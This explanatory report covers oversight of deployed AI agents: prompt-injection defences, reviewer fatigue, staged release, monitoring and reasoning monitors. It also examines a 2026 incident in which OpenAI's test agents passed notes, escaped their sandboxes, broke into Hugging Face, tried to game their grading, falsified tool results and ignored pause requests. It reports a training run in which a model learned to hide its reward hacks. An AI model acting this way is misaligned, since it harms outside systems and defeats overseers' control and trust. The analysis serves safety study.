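Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. For each setting, they ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All the settings below included a basic defence that keeps repeating the user's original request to the agent.

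| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A filter that limits the agent to tools the request seems to need | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, with rules on where each action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, with stricter rules on any contact with untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The rules work only if the recorded history is correct. *Formal Runtime Verification* points out that an attacker may be able to write into the record that the rules depend on. At the retailer, a rule that requires clearance before payment would be worthless if the refund agent could write "cleared" itself. FORGE also did not check the agent's final written answers in this test, and the attacks that still had an effect used those answers.

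Some rules are harder to enforce than others. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that the classical theory of program monitors does not fully fit agents, partly because some conditions require a fallible judgement and some effects are irreversible. A computer can check "pay no more than $200" exactly, but checking "pay only genuine claims" requires a judgement about each claim.

### How much people can review

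When no rule can settle a question, the retailer can ask a person. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

Suppose a careful review takes three minutes, since the requests that reach a person are harder than average. Reviewing 5% of the 2,000 daily requests means 100 reviews, which take five hours and cost $150 at $30 an hour. Reviewing half means 1,000 reviews, which take fifty hours and cost $1,500. If the agent makes 20 wrong payments a day of $40 each, they cost $800 in total, so reviewing half the requests would cost almost twice as much as it could save.

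Reviewing 5% of claims pays for itself if it stops four wrong payments a day. A random 5% would include only one wrong payment on average, so the retailer should mostly choose claims that look risky, but still pick some at random in case a new fault affects claims that look safe. If a fault affects a tenth of all refunds, 20 random reviews have an 88% chance of including at least one affected refund.

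Telukunta and colleagues argue that an organisation should plan its review capacity for the busiest period. They express this as an inequality:

*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents),

where *V* is the variety of situations that people can handle or agents can produce, and *G* is the gain from tools that sort and summarise cases for reviewers. It is hard to see how a company would measure "variety", but the point about peaks is practical. If claims triple after Christmas, the five hours become fifteen, and the retailer needs extra staff or a plan for making customers wait.

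The reviewer also needs the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

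They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
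| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect helped further, since the adjusted difference could plausibly be zero. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were also unpaid and knew that their job was to judge requests. An employee who sees one unsafe request in a hundred may well be less alert.

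A reviewer can also miss a problem because the software behind the display failed to detect it. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, it cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Automatically blocking the violations that software can recognise seems safer than asking a tired person to notice them.

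### Automation bias and empty approval

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on automation bias, or excessive trust in automated systems, in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The retailer's reviewers face the same temptation if approving a refund takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation. Requiring a sentence of explanation for either decision would remove that difference but slow reviews down.

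Repetition makes the problem worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users who see many confirmation requests start to approve them without looking. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how this could make more review less safe. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*, and then becomes less reliable with each further review. After *ℓ* reviews, reliability is

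*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 would catch about three quarters of the false claims among 100, while two such reviewers with 50 claims each would catch them all. In Turan's simulation of 125 coding actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 22% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72%. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not measure how quickly real people do. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones.

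Reid and colleagues warn that review can become a formality long before a failure reveals it. The override rates and response times that IMDA recommends tracking can expose the problem sooner. For example, if a reviewer handles 100 risky-looking claims a day and about ten are false, a careful reviewer should reject around 50 in a five-day week. A reviewer who rejects only two and spends ten seconds on each claim finishes the day's reviewing in 17 minutes instead of five hours, and their approvals are probably very weak evidence that the claims are true.

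Each measure can be misleading on its own, because a low override rate may mean that the agent has improved, and a quick decision may mean that the display is clear. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the combined effect decided faster than those who saw only the log, without approving more unsafe requests. The retailer can test its reviewers by planting some claims it knows are false and cancelling the payments afterwards. A reviewer who performed like the volunteers with the shortest description would approve about 11 of 20 such claims.

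Monitoring reviewers does not keep them skilled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight requires. Someone who only approves refunds gradually forgets how to investigate one. If staff decided a few claims each week without seeing the agent's recommendation, they would stay in practice, and the retailer could compare their decisions with the agent's.

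### What limits cost in usefulness

Safety measures that stop an agent from doing its work can do more harm than they prevent. Suppose the AgentDojo rates applied to the retailer, and 20 of its 2,000 daily requests were attacks that would each cost it $200 if they succeeded. Replacing the tool filter with the first set of FORGE rules would stop about 0.4 more attacks a day, saving around $90, but would leave about 216 more legitimate requests unfinished. The change would not be worthwhile for refunds, but it might be if a single successful attack could expose every customer's bank details.

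Limits can also make agents more useful. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer into rules, then ran three models with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline's tasks. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake and try again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports that checks before each action can raise success rates by preventing incorrect database changes that the agent could not later repair.

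These results probably differ because the airline's rules fit the task more closely. They blocked actions that were already mistakes, such as cancelling a booking when the policy did not allow it. The strictest AgentDojo rules blocked almost any important action after the agent had read untrusted content, which most office work involves. The retailer should therefore write narrow rules where it can, and test them on both honest claims and attacks.

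One limit can also make another less necessary. GovTech let its developers run coding agents in isolated environments, where the agents could execute some commands without asking each time, so the people approving commands had less to do. The retailer could similarly let the refund agent pay small, cleared claims on its own, because the cap and the 24-hour delay limit the damage. It could then use its five hours of review on the rest. If real use goes well, the retailer may want to loosen these limits, but doubling the hourly cap would also double the most it could lose before anyone intervened.

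## Releasing agents in stages and monitoring them

The right limits for the retailer's agents depend on how the agents behave with real customers, and the retailer can only learn that by letting them work. It can begin with few claims and tight limits, so that early mistakes do little damage, and loosen the limits as it gathers evidence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

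The retailer faces a small version of this dilemma. Before launch, it can redesign the refund agent in a few days, but nobody knows which claims the agent will handle badly. Two years later, staff will know its faults well, but the clerks it replaced will have left, so the retailer would have to hire and train more than eight people before it could switch the agent off.

Collingridge recommended relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Adaptive governance applies this to rules by having an organisation set provisional limits, watch what happens and revise them. IMDA recommends it for agents because the technology changes quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast it with conventional approval, which requires a complete list of a system's activities before launch. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, so many agents never get past the experimental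 stage. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation might instead treat an agent like an apprentice and give it more duties as it proves reliable, although an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held responsible for its mistakes.

This approach works only while the organisation can still go back to its old process, which is a reason to keep some clerks deciding claims. It is also poor at catching slow effects. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff. If it is biased, the worst consequences may be apparent only when someone compares many companies that use such agents. The people harmed by early mistakes may also gain nothing from the lessons. If the agent rejects a customer's honest claim during a trial, the customer needs a quick appeal to a person.

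### Widening and narrowing permissions

An organisation can limit a release by restricting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. GovTech restricted all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Only its own developers could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. During this phase GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools, and had testers attack the safeguards. It then began adding outside tools a few at a time and extending access to developers in other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

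GovTech widened access as its controls became ready. An organisation whose agent makes payments also needs evidence of how often the agent is wrong. The retailer might plan four stages:

| Stage | Claims the agent decides | Limit per refund | Most it could pay in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alongside staff | None, but staff compare its proposals with their own decisions | None paid | $0 |
| First release | 100 a day | $50 | $5,000 |
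| Wider release | 500 a day | $100 | $50,000 |
| Full release | 2,000 a day | $200 | $400,000, or $100,000 with the daily cap |

The first release would produce 3,000 decisions in thirty days. If they are varied and independent and none is seriously wrong, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But a fault that affects every claim on one day in a hundred has a 74% chance of not appearing in those thirty days. The plan should therefore set a minimum number of days as well as claims.

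The retailer should also decide how long the test will last before starting it. Suppose the agent fails on one claim in 700, or about once a week at this stage. The chance of a week without failures is 37%. If managers widen the release after the first clean week, they have a 90% chance of getting one within five weeks, so the rule would hold back few agents with this failure rate.

A small release can also hide failures that depend on scale. In the kettle example, twenty false refunds a day made the stock agent order too little, and a reserve of 140 kettles ran out in a week. If the refund agent handled a random 5% of claims, it might pay one false refund a day, and the same reserve would last 140 days. The retailer could instead give the agent every claim for a few products, including kettles. For those products, the agents would interact as much as in a full release, but any shortage would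 not affect the rest of the stock.

Narrowing an agent's release should be quicker than widening it. The retailer might return to the previous stage, even before anyone knows the cause, if the agent pays the wrong person, failures exceed an agreed number or the logs stop working. If the agent goes from 500 claims a day back to 100 for a week, staff decide 400 more claims a day. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs about $2,800 for the week, while every extra day at the wider stage exposes the retailer to another $45,000 of possible payments.

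### Changes that reopen the assessment

Evidence from a release applies to the model, tools, instructions and surroundings that produced it. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which events will trigger a review, such as model updates, altered tools, business changes, worse performance and new legal requirements. It also suggests sorting changes by risk, so that refining a prompt gets a light review while a new model or more autonomy gets a full one.

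Even a small prompt change may have a large effect. In Huang and colleagues' simulated clinic, a description of one clinician's experience reversed the result in every run. Telling the retailer's refund agent to "make every effort to keep customers happy" could change more decisions than a new model would. It is safer to sort changes by the actions they could affect, and to rerun a standard set of past claims after every change.

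A new tool also creates new combinations. Ten tools can form 90 ordered pairs in which one tool's output feeds into the other, and an eleventh tool adds 20 more. Testers can start with the pairs in which a tool that reads private data or untrusted text feeds into one that sends something out.

A new model may be better on average but worse at one kind of claim. The retailer can give the new version 100 claims a day while the old one handles the other 1,900, so that both handle claims from the same season and the same fraudsters. However, this will not show much about rare faults. If the old model fails on one claim in 1,000 and the new one on two, then in 3,000 claims each the retailer should expect three failures from the old model and six from the new one, and chance often produces a gap of that size. Replaying 60,000 past claims through both would give about 60 failures against 120, which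 is a much clearer difference. The retailer's contract should also let it keep a fixed version of the model, or at least require notice of updates so that the retailer knows when there is a change to review.

Some changes have no release date. For example, the refund agent's notes on past customers grow every day. Repeating the standard claims each month with the agent's current memory would help the retailer notice changes that none of its triggers cover.

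### Agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, where, why and how. They assess three ways to increase it.

An agent identifier marks an action or message as coming from an agent. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An identifier can come with an "agent card" that lists the underlying model and its test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for every running copy of an agent. If three copies of the fraud agent share one account, the retailer cannot tell which cleared a false claim. Identifiers that work across companies need shared identity systems.

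An identifier does not show who is influencing the agent. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out those actions.

Real-time monitoring uses software to check activity as it happens and flag or block anything suspicious. It suits clear rules, such as spending limits and bans on sending out private data. It can also combine information about several agents to detect patterns, such as collusion on prices, that may not be visible in any one agent's activity. It does not require long-term storage. Chan and colleagues compare it to a chat filter that deletes a harmful message without keeping a record of the conversation.

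Activity logs help people investigate problems that nobody recognised at the time. For each refund, the retailer should record the claim, the versions of the model and instructions, the documents the agent read, its exchanges with the fraud agent, any human approval and the payment. The payment system should also keep its own log. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer's logs are better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs may reveal more about the tool's effects. IMDA advises making it impossible to delete records of failures.

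*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents are in some ways easier to observe than people, because software can record their work automatically, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. If each of the 2,000 daily claims takes 20 steps, the retailer's log gains 40,000 entries a day. Reading them at five seconds each would take one person 56 hours. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend search and summary tools, a readable format for every handoff between agents, and a map of which agents exchange information. They also suggest testing these measures by asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished case and recording how long they take and what they miss.

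Detailed records of what agents do can compromise users' privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people used to do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. A company that runs agents for many customers can observe all of them, and it or a government could abuse that power. Even the retailer's logs might contain a doctor's letter that a customer sent to explain a late return. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving agents test tasks, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes, but these reveal less about real use.

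Chan and colleagues propose giving each person only the detail and records their job requires. At the retailer, managers could see daily totals, analysts could see claims without names, and an investigator could open a named file only for a stated reason. Deleting old records also protects customers, but it makes slow effects harder to trace, since these may appear after the original agent is no longer in use. The retailer could keep amounts and decisions for several years and delete the supporting documents after a few months.

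These measures also need someone in a position to apply them, and no deployer monitors a person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Chan and colleagues discuss asking cloud companies to identify large deployments of this kind, which would extend the surveillance risk to more of the economy. They present all their measures as options for further study, not for immediate adoption.

### What to watch across the whole system

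A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a problem that involves several agents. The retailer therefore also needs to measure the system as a whole, though any of these measures can change for harmless reasons.

| Signal | Possible problem | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| More messages per claim | Agents are passing a task back and forth | Claims have become more complicated |
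| Messages through an unexpected channel | Agents are using a shared file to influence each other | An employee has set up a new workflow |
| Agents increasingly make the same choice | They are copying each other or share a fault | The evidence has become clearer |
| More computing time or tool use per claim | An agent is stuck, or an attacker is overloading it | Customers are sending longer documents |
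| Results move away from the approved goal | An agent is gaming its measure, or its memory has changed its behaviour | Customers or products have changed |

Message volume is most informative when measured per claim. If the agents normally exchange six messages per claim, a rise from 12,000 messages on an ordinary day to 36,000 when claims triple after Christmas is not a concern. Twelve messages per claim would be a concern even on a quiet day, because agents that keep handing a task to each other can overload the system before any single action looks wrong.

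The retailer needs a list of expected channels to notice an unexpected one. It can then compare that list with the files each agent reads and writes. A file that both the refund and fraud agents have started to use deserves attention even if every note in it is accurate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated without being told to, and investigators later examined the warnings that people had missed.

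Convergence between agents can look like success. Suppose the fraud agent usually places a hold on 100 of the 2,000 claims, and the number falls to ten. Fraud may have declined, or the fraud agent may have begun to rely on the refund agent's notes. Staff could check by giving the fraud agent some old false claims without the notes. For pricing agents, Chan and colleagues suggest correlated price movements as a sign of collusion, although sellers' prices also move together when their costs rise.

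Drift is easy to miss if the monitor compares each week only with the one before. Suppose the average refund starts at $40 and rises by 1% a week. An alarm set for weekly increases of 5% will never sound, yet after a year the average will be about $67, and the retailer will be paying about $54,000 more a day than at the start. If the alarm instead compares each week with the original $40, it will sound in the fifth week. The baseline should change only when someone approves a new one.

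### When most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 2 of the 2,000 daily requests go wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it produces

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real alarms and 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20 false ones.

That makes about 22 alarms a day, of which about two are real. Any one alarm has about an 8% chance of being real, even though a "90% accurate" monitor sounds like one that people should usually believe.

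The retailer can tolerate this. Reviewing 22 claims at three minutes each takes just over an hour, and briefly delaying 20 honest refunds does little harm. Stopping the whole agent at every alarm would be a mistake, because it would stop 22 times a day. IMDA advises matching the response to the risk, so that minor alerts wait for a scheduled review and serious ones pause the agent until someone has checked them.

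The number of checks matters as much as their quality. If the monitor checks all 20 steps of every claim and wrongly flags 1% of the steps, it will raise about 400 false alarms a day, which would take 20 hours to review. Reviewers who find that nearly every alarm is false may stop looking closely. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with the best display let almost a quarter of unsafe requests through. If reviewers missed the same share, they and the monitor together would stop an average of about 1.4 of the two daily failures.

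The retailer gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few failures:

| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |

A second check can have a similar effect. If another monitor with the same error rates examines only the flagged claims, and its errors are independent, it will pass on about 1.6 real alarms and 0.2 false ones. But if both monitors use the same model and err on the same documents, most of the 20 false alarms will remain. IMDA's suggestion that agents monitor other agents has this weakness when the agents are too similar.

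The daily total is also useful. If alarms are independent, it will usually be between about 12 and 32. Fifty alarms in a day would suggest that something had changed, perhaps the claims, the agent or the monitor, and would be worth investigating even before anyone had confirmed a failure. A day without alarms would be just as suspicious, because it would probably mean that the monitor had stopped working.

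### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. If the refund agent writes that it will approve a doubtful claim so that it can close the case within five minutes, the retailer learns about the specification gaming before it pays the refund. Reid and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match what a model does next, but still consider it one of the best tools available.

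Penalising a model for writing about shortcuts can make it less likely to mention the ones it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

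If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention its hacks less. The penalty may not have caused the increase in hacking, which can also grow during ordinary training. A developer who counted only mentions would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

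A company that never trains a model can make a similar mistake. If the retailer tries several prompts and keeps whichever produces the fewest worrying phrases in the agent's written reasoning, it may be selecting an agent that mentions less. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal. IMDA encourages organisations to feed monitoring findings back into training data. This is reasonable for confirmed mistakes, such as a refund to the wrong person, but risky for written reasoning. The retailer should choose between versions by auditing the refunds each one makes, and use the reasoning to decide which refunds to audit.

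### California's freeway ban on Waymo

A regulator can also narrow the conditions under which a deployed system operates. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo emphasised that the incidents at the closure caused no injuries or collisions.

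The restriction covered both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The cars could still use city streets. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The wider pause made sense because cars that share software are likely to share its faults.

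Waymo's cars could have a good overall safety record and still have a serious weakness at roadworks, because rare situations have little effect on an average over all miles. Suppose that, away from roadworks, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 passed roadworks, where the cars were 100 times as likely to injure someone as a human driver is on an average mile. Including those miles would lower the overall figure only from 82% to about 81%.

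The regulator acted on repeated behaviour without waiting for an injury, and restricted only the driving it had found hazardous. The ban could still lead to more injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. To judge this, the regulator would need injury rates for freeways alone, including the risk to road workers.

Before the ban, the department had required corrective action and imposed restrictions, but the cars had continued to enter construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. Another month of ordinary freeway driving would be weak evidence for lifting the ban, since the cars might meet few closures in that time. Trials on a closed course, with many layouts of cones, signs and patrol cars, would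 test the behaviour that led to the ban.

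## Investigating an incident and repairing the safeguards

Barring Waymo's cars from California's freeways stopped the dangerous driving there but did not repair the cars. An organisation that has halted a system still has to find out why it failed, fix the cause and test the fix before restarting. The best-documented attempt to do this for AI agents followed the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

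### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the agents shared a server from which they could install software. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

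The trouble began two months earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, turning the server into a message board. Most of the later dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day as that account.

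| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees the board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | ExploitGym agents gain administrator control of the server | An alert leads on-call staff to the board, and they let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents puts the server out of action | Security staff rebuild it, which also erases the board, and the tests restart |
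| 8–10 July | Agents start a new board, reach the internet again and find 14 Hugging Face access keys that users had exposed | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July and announces the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert starts OpenAI's investigation, which connects the two break-ins the next day |

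The alert on 19 July came more than seven weeks after OpenAI staff first saw the board, and it concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems. By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions. The agents had also broken into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

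Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

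The agents soon divided the work. Some looked for flaws, others for access keys, and a few mainly coordinated. One coordinator took over the notes of the agent that started the board. It had a much larger computing budget than that agent and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents used words such as HOLD, GO and VETO to avoid disrupting each other, though some ignored requests to pause.

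The agents were trying to get a better score. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read ExploitGym's published description, which led them to expect a check that each flag was obtained through the intended flaw. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

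### Which parts were emergent

Several elements of the incident were already present in single agents. On 13 May, for example, an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face key to look for a missing file. A tester could have found this kind of cheating by giving one agent an impossible task and watching it for long enough.

Other behaviour could occur only in a group. Agents running out of budget tried experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others information about the grading. One coordinator urged an agent to go ahead with one because the result would help hundreds of others. Agents also took on each other's goals. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part.

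Once an agent had shown that Hugging Face's servers would reveal internal files, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents may have influenced one another, but copies of one model may also respond in the same way to the same opportunity. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the grading, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping others. If those classifications are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same problem, though they learnt about the opportunity from the board.

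Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, but accept they would need more experiments to be sure. The obvious experiment would repeat the test with the same model, tasks and budgets but no shared server. Outsiders cannot run it because OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, a sensible precaution that also made a piece of evidence unavailable.

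### Separating the causes with CAST

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is the companion to STPA for investigating incidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson sets it out in the *CAST Handbook* (2019). As in STPA, the investigator starts with the loss, the constraint and the control structure. For each controller, the investigator asks what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed right with the information available. The investigator then looks for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, and finally recommends changes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on a similar approach from aviation, which separates an unsafe act from the conditions that made it likely.

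In this case the loss is the entry into Hugging Face, and the constraint is that agents under test must not affect outside systems. OpenAI's published account supports the analysis below, although the last column is partly inference.

| Controller | What went wrong | Why it may have made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | It rewarded some agents for breaking out of bounds | The grading checked results more than methods |
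| Designers of the test | Agents worked for days on tasks they could not solve | Large budgets reveal a model's full ability |
| Sandbox | The shared server carried messages and gave a route to the internet | Agents needed to install software |
| Monitoring | Monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests | OpenAI had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents |
| On-call staff and leaders | The tests continued after 27 June and restarted on 7 July | Signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test |

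OpenAI traces the agents' habits to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents legitimately work together. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a trend within one run, and OpenAI improved its detector using what it had learnt from the incident.

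The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to act on those habits. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more computing budget were also more likely to join the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw, yet models had found accepted answers to 78% of the tasks. Unless the estimate is too high, some of those earlier answers probably used unintended methods too, and nobody noticed because the grading did not check which method was used.

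Several safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers were missing from the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness from its products could reduce attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It is unclear whether those experiments included the research model. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tested it on. Some safeguards have to be off in a test of hacking ability, because otherwise the test measures the safeguards, but a monitor that only watches and raises the alarm can stay on without causing this problem.

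Poor escalation is the hardest cause to excuse. One team saw the board in late May. The on-call staff found it again on 27 June and advised that the run did not need to stop. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July discovered that someone had taken over the server, but did not know about the board or understand its importance. They closed the known route and restarted the tests. OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach them. It says that such behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which suggests that each team thought the part of the problem it saw was another team's responsibility.

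The July restart also shows why closing one route was not enough. Using different methods from before, agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, within a day of the restart, and had a new board that afternoon. According to OpenAI, these agents had trained while the first board existed, so erasing it did not remove what training had reinforced. Stopping the run in June was probably the easiest way to prevent this particular attack, but the problems in training are more likely to cause the next one.

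### OpenAI's account, METR's and the critics'

OpenAI admitted its involvement in the incident on 21 July, and in August its executives spoke in Las Vegas about the months of note-passing (Fortune, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). OpenAI and METR both published full reports on 26 August. The reports agree on most of what the agents did but differ on motive and on the reliability of the records.

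OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about how the grading worked. In their sample of 100 agents, 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other runs, and at least 86 of those were also interested in the grading. The difference still matters for repairs, because hiding the answers would not stop agents that are trying to learn about the grader.

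The disagreement about records is more serious. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of the agents' actions affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI (roughly 7%). One transcript showed a harmless command, but the result came from a different, hidden command. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials, and the two organisations may be using "logs" for different things. Even so, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent could not have altered.

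OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing. They had so much text to analyse that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and they caught it making mistakes. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions.

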